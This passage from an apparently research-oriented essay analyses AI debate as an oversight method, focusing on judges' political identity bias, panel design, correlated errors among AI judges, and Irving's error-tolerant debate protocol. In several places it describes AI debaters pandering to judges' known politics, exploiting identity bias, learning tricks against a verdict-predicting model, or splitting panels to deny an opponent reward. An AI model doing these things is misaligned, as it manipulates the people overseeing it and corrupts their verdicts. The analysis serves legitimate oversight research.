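One advantage of debate over this procedure is that the opponent is rewarded for finding the contradiction the judge missed. Recchia and colleagues tested a very small version of this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. Participants who talked to the model and also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than if they had just trusted it. Neither side replied to the other's argument,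 so the result provides little evidence about a full debate.

### What the experiments leave out

An experiment that fully tested whether group identity biases judges would need to record which group each judge identifies with, vary whether the answer to the same question suits that group's views, use debaters trained to win, and include some questions without a known answer. Researchers have tried some of these separately.

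According to Carro and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, shows that optimising debaters for persuasiveness improved judges' accuracy. The debaters could read a source text that the judges couldn't see. The improvement in accuracy suggests that persuasive skill helps the honest side more when judges have no stake in the answer, but it doesn't show which side would benefit if judges preferred the false answer from the start.

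Questions without a known answer are harder to study because researchers can't check whether the verdicts are correct. Carro and colleagues left politically polarised topics out of their 2026 experiment for this reason. Their earlier experiment with AI judges, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used subjective questions, which included moral dilemmas and disputes such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Before each debate, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, then chose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge instead of the one they had favoured when nobody was judging.

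This finding weakens one protection discussed in the previous section, the incentive to tell the truth that a debater had when it could choose its own answer. A debater that knows the judge's politics may choose the answer that suits those politics, even without being trained to. If both debaters do so, neither argues for the other side. The AI judge in this experiment did not hold the views in the description, so the results don't show whether pandering would have won.

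Li Shi and colleagues (2024) had people read AI-written debates on controversial issues. Carro and colleagues report that debates between several AI characters changed the readers' beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but had some protective effect on people strongly prone to bias. The study aimed to reduce confirmation bias, not to test whether a judge would side with the debater who was right.

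### An experiment that would test identity

The gun table from the motivated numeracy experiment offers a way to combine the missing parts, because swapping its column headings reverses the correct answer. Two AI debaters could argue over whether crime fell more often in cities with a handgun ban or in cities without one, and a human judge would decide who had read the figures correctly. The experiment could run as follows:

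1. A few weeks beforehand, researchers ask participants about their party, their worldview and their beliefs about gun control. The delay keeps these questions from reminding judges of their politics just before a debate. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a similar two-stage survey, measuring Americans' party identity before they talked to a chatbot with an assigned party and opinion.
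2. Each judge receives tables whose correct reading is congenial, uncongenial or neutral, in random order. The neutral tables are about skin cream.
3. Researchers randomly assign judges to read the table alone, to consult one AI or to watch a debate.
4. Some debates use ordinary models. Others use models trained to win verdicts, either with or without information about the judge's politics.
5. Researchers compare judges' accuracy on congenial and uncongenial tables in each condition.

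The researchers would probably train the debater against a model that predicts human verdicts. They would then have to test the debater on new people, because it might learn tricks that work only on that model. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that large experiments can randomly vary both a model's training and its access to personal information.

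The main result would be the congeniality gap. It was about 9 points when Stagnaro and colleagues had Americans read such tables alone. The other figures in this table are invented to show what different results would mean.

| Possible result | Table alone | Ordinary debaters | Debaters trained to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate corrects the bias | 9 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Debate leaves the bias unchanged | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points |
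| Training exploits the bias | 9 points | 3 points | 20 points |

Measuring the gap would also help distinguish appeals to identity from other tactics. If trained debaters won with length or jargon, judges should become less accurate on congenial, uncongenial and neutral tables alike. If they won by appealing to identity, judges should become less accurate mostly on uncongenial tables. The researchers would still need the earlier answers about gun control, because a difference in prior beliefs could produce the same gap.

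The experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. If researchers collect N verdicts in each of two conditions, half of them on congenial tables, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about √(2/N). They would need about 7,700 verdicts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that debate had halved a 9-point gap. Judges in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes per debate, so each condition would take roughly 1,400 hours of judging. With the 448 verdicts per condition in that study, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 19 points, so a small experiment could reveal a very harmful effect of training but would miss a moderate one.

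The table has a known answer, so the researchers would need another method for questions without one. They could ask judges to decide debates about the near future, such as whether violent crime will fall in a particular city next year, and score the verdicts when the figures come out. This method would not work for disputes about what caused past events or which policy is better.

For those disputes, researchers could test whether verdicts change when only an irrelevant detail does, as Kahan's team did with court judges. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a city's new policing scheme was good value for money. Half the judges read that a Democratic mayor introduced it, and the other half read that a Republican did, with every argument unchanged. The mayor's party shouldn't affect the verdict, so the test can reveal a bias for or against a party even if nobody knows the right answer.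 But it would miss an error that judges make whichever party they read about.

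## Choosing judges, panels and protocols that tolerate identity bias

Developers who expect identity bias can look for less biased judges, combine the votes of several judges, or change the rules so that a few wrong answers don't decide the debate. Politically balanced panels have the strongest evidence, although most of it comes from fact-checking rather than AI debate. No known trait reliably identifies unbiased judges, and the most ambitious change to the rules is still a theoretical proposal.

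### Selecting individual judges

Experts seem to resist the bias mainly when their training covers what to disregard, and numerate people read statistics more accurately but are no less biased. A trait that predicted fairness would be more useful for choosing judges, and the most promising candidate so far is science curiosity, which Kahan and colleagues tested in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017).

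Participants chose which of two news stories they would rather read. One headline reported evidence of human-caused climate change and the other reported evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers varied which headline presented its evidence as surprising. Less curious people tended to choose the story that suited their politics, while more curious people tended to choose the surprising one, even when it went against their politics. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to choose the story that went against their politics, with a margin of error of 19 points.

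This experiment measured what people wanted to read, not how they judged it. A debate already makes the judge hear both sides, so choosing a judge who would have sought out the other side anyway may add little. Kahan's team had also noticed in earlier surveys that as curiosity rose, views of contentious risks tended to move in the same direction on both sides. That is closer to what a debate needs, but it is only a correlation. Yale University's press release, *Antidote for partisanship?* (2017), cautions that it is unclear whether curiosity would help on other controversial issues.

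In Kahan's survey, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were more politically divided over climate change, so the trait may not be a better criterion for choosing judges. Reason, an American magazine, reports the suggestion that high scorers are "simply better at screening information for identity-congruent inferences", though the survey can't establish this.

Developers could instead test candidates for the bias directly, by asking politically charged questions with known answers and measuring the gap in accuracy between answers that suit a candidate's politics and answers that don't. This would work for extreme partisans but not for ordinary ones. With 50 questions of each kind, the margin of error on one person's gap is about 20 points, while the average gap among Americans reading politically charged tables was 9 points. Measuring one person's gap to within 6 points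 would take about 1,100 questions.

A cheaper option is to recruit judges from a country where the question is not politically charged, though they might know less about the subject.

### Why a majority cancels only some errors

The case for panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If judges err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. It becomes less reliable if each judge is more likely to be wrong.

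Suppose a debater defends a false answer in a way that flatters one political group, and that judges from that group are right 30% of the time while all other judges are right 90% of the time. If 70% of the pool belongs to the flattered group, a randomly chosen judge is right with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48. With an evenly split pool, the probability is 0.60. The table shows how often a majority would be right.

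| Judges on the panel | Pool 70% flattered | Pool evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 47% | 65% |
| 11 | 45% | 75% |
| 101 | 34% | 98% |

With these figures, adding judges helps as long as the flattered group makes up less than two thirds of the pool. Developers should also set the composition of each panel instead of drawing judges at random, because about one in nine random panels of eleven from the evenly split pool would contain eight or more flattered judges.

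Balance helps because the two groups' biases cancel out on average. If unbiased judges would be right with probability *h*, and group loyalty lowers this by *b* in one group and raises it by *b* in the other, the average over both groups is still *h*. In the example, *h* is 60% and *b* is 30 points. Balancing a panel can't make up for poor underlying ability, however. On a harder question, where the two groups were right 20% and 70% of the time, each vote would have a 45% chance of being right, and a larger panel would do worse.

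For opposing biases to cancel out, they also have to be about equal in size, and developers have to balance the panel on the division that causes them. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may still be lopsided by religion or education, and training would reward a debater for exploiting that imbalance. Balancing the panel also can't remove an error that both groups share.

Shared errors are a serious problem for panels of AI judges, which developers may want to use in place of expensive human ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of judges based on a single model had a correlation between 0.66 and 0.71 for one model family and above 0.94 for another. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent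 judges, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to fewer than one and a half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem, and in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) a majority of five AI judges did no better than the best single one.

AI judges may also err in the same direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the three best small models' errors came from accepting wrong solutions. If developers need an AI substitute for human judges, training it on the verdicts of balanced human panels would probably be safer than counting the votes of many AI judges.

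### Balanced panels of ordinary people

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested politically balanced panels on published news articles supplied by Facebook, whose algorithms had selected them partly because they seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of the articles. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings within balanced panels of different sizes.

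The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When participants could see who had published each article, the average rating of a panel of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62, and a panel of 22 reached 0.66. The comparison slightly favours the panels, because it is easier to agree with the average of three experts than with any one of them. Still, this is a good result for people who did no research, and the panels did about as well on political articles as on others.

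People who scored higher on cognitive reflection or political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, whichever party they preferred. Allen and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that better reasoning makes people more polarised. Restricting a panel of 26 to such people did not significantly improve its performance, but roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers. Choosing able judges can therefore save money even if a large mixed panel would be just as accurate.

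The study has limits as a guide to AI debate. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, which could mean that Democrats were more accurate or that the fact-checkers shared their outlook. Nobody had optimised the headlines to fool these panels, whereas training would optimise a debater's arguments to persuade its judges. Allen and colleagues warn that balancing panels is convenient in the United States because its two main factions are about equal in size. Elsewhere, a majority could vote to accept falsehoods about an ethnic minority.

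Cost is another difficulty. Each rating took about 36 seconds, and a panel of ten cost roughly $0.90 per article. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment spent about 11 minutes on each debate. At the same rate of pay, 100,000 verdicts would cost about $165,000 with one judge per debate and $1.65 million with ten.

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola placed people in groups consisting only of Democrats or only of Republicans and asked about politically loaded facts, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of other group members. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's.

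This is evidence that members of one party have useful information to give each other and don't just reinforce a shared error, but it may not carry over to verdicts in a debate. The participants estimated quantities, so someone who was far off could learn from someone who was closer. A judge chooses between two answers, and if 70% of a group has chosen the false one, its members mostly see that answer. Becker also stressed that the participants had a motive to be accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the value of such exchanges depends on where the group's estimates start and how much a few members dominate.

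Balanced groups are probably still the better choice. Allen and colleagues review research in which both balanced and one-party groups improved on individual judgement, but balanced groups improved more. Outside the laboratory, *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. But editors choose what to work on, so the diversity may not have caused the higher quality.

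### Voting, confidence and discussion

UK AISI's open questions for research on human supervision include pooling judges' answers, weighting them by confidence and letting judges talk to each other. Carro and colleagues provide the first substantial evidence on all three from AI debate. Their evidence comes from the little-known scientific topics on which judges working alone had also improved.

After the experiment, the researchers grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three to study voting. In half the panels, most members had started with the correct general belief about the topic. In a weighted vote, more confident judges counted for more.

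| Panels | Weighted vote right before debate | Weighted vote right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Most members had the correct belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Most members had the mistaken belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| All panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came mostly from the debates. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so pooling their votes added around 6 points. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, so weighting the votes raised the overall score by only two panels out of 72. Debate more than doubled the accuracy of panels with a mistaken majority, which are the most relevant to identity bias, but they were still wrong more often than right.

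Weighting votes by confidence makes sense when confident judges are more accurate, as they were here, where judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. But on politically charged questions, loyalty may also make judges confident. In the evenly split pool described earlier, judges were right 60% of the time on average. If the flattered judges were so sure that their votes counted double, the correct answer would receive only half the total weight, and even a very large panel would do no better than a coin toss. Developers could reduce this risk by weighting judges by how well their confidence had matched their accuracy on earlier charged questions, but they would need charged questions with known answers.

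In one experiment, discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. After reading debates, 127 people talked them over in small groups for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. People who discussed the debate with two AI models became about 3 points more accurate, which could easily be due to chance. UK AISI cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy, so this result may depend on the task. But discussion takes time and makes judges' errors less independent, so separate votes seem the better default.

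The same paper found another danger in panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority often gave way to the majority, and did so somewhat more often when they were right. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, a mistaken minority was more likely to give way than a correct one. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had instructed these judges to hold their beliefs, and a person's political loyalties may be harder to shift.

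Separate votes from a balanced panel would also show developers where judges are dividing by group. If one group chose the correct answer 30% of the time and the other 90%, twenty judges from each would be enough to reveal the difference clearly. Developers could then withhold the reward from that debate or send it to more judges. Detecting a 9-point difference would take about 480 judges from each group, so in a single debate this check would catch only severe cases. Developers could look for smaller differences by pooling many debates on one topic. But if they withheld rewards whenever the panel divided, a debater likely to lose might learn to divide it so that its opponent gained nothing.

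### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A panel can be accurate on average and still fail on the particular questions that a debater steers towards it. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving describes a protocol from 2025 that is meant to survive a limited number of such failures, even when nobody knows where they are. It applies to debates that break a claim into smaller questions and put some of these to a human. Alice argues that the claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. The debate runs as follows:

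1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will reject the human's answers. The set may contain at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of all questions.
2. Alice and Bob debate the claim and put smaller questions to the human.
3. Whenever they reach a question in Bob's set, he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds despite his changes.

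If the claim is false and the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can put exactly those questions in his set and supply the right answers, which leaves Alice no human error to exploit. With perfect play, she can win only if some argument for her claim would survive any set of errors of that size.

The drawback is that Bob may also overrule correct answers. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a handgun ban reduced crime, and her whole case rests on one good study. Bob can reverse the human's verdict that the study is sound, and Alice loses. To win, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the study, such as hospital records of gunshot wounds. Her loss shows only that she could not support her claim securely enough, not that the claim is false.

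Bob can't write a list covering every possible question, so the post suggests freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Cliff decides whether to reject each question, and the protocol resets him every time so that his decisions can't depend on the course of the debate. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions would show whether he rejects too many. Cliff must already have a good strategy when he is frozen, and working one out in advance may be very hard. The protocol is also awkward to test with people playing the debaters, because researchers can't save and restore a person's state of mind. The post gives no experimental results.

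### When errors cluster on a few topics

The rule about ε must specify which questions the fraction refers to. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive from those that trained debaters would ask them. People may rarely make errors on ordinary questions but often make them on the debaters' questions, so a good record on ordinary questions is not enough to make a debate safe.

Identity bias can cause many more errors when debaters steer toward the questions that trigger it. Suppose 2% of ordinary questions are politically charged, and judges get 70% of those wrong and everything else right. They then get 1.4% of ordinary questions wrong. But if trained debaters steer their arguments so that 40% of the questions they ask are charged, the judges will get 28% of all the debaters' questions wrong.

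Setting ε at 2% fails in different ways depending on how Bob's limit works. If the limit is a share of ordinary questions, he can reject the human's answer to every charged question. This stops false claims from winning through the judges' bias, but it also stops any true claim that depends on a charged question from winning. If the limit is a share of the questions that debaters ask, Bob can reject only a twentieth of the charged ones, and most of the judges' errors remain. Raising ε to 28% would cover the errors but let him overturn more than a quarter of all answers.

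A reader of the post raised a similar objection using the problem of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Only a tiny share of all questions about programs are relevant to that one program, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer. Questions about whether a handgun ban reduced crime are likewise a tiny share of possible questions, and judges from one group tend to get them wrong together. Alice may seem to have four separate arguments when each depends on judges trusting the same kind of source. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

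Choosing ε is difficult for the same reason. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to give a sample of questions to larger and more expert teams, then see how often ordinary judges disagree with them. On political questions, however, the teams may share the bias they are supposed to measure. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. That would find the most caution that still allows useful results, which may be less than developers need.

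Alice might avoid some of this by moving the argument away from charged questions. The Danish councillors misread figures about schools along political lines only when labels showed which school was public and which was private. A debate could ask one judge to compare crime rates in regions A and B without mentioning guns, and ask another to check the totals. Questions about arithmetic are common, so Bob could not reject them all without exceeding his limit. No published experiment appears to have tried this in an AI debate. It would not work for every step, because a judge must still decide whether the cities were comparable and whether the ban caused the difference, which requires knowing what the debate is about.
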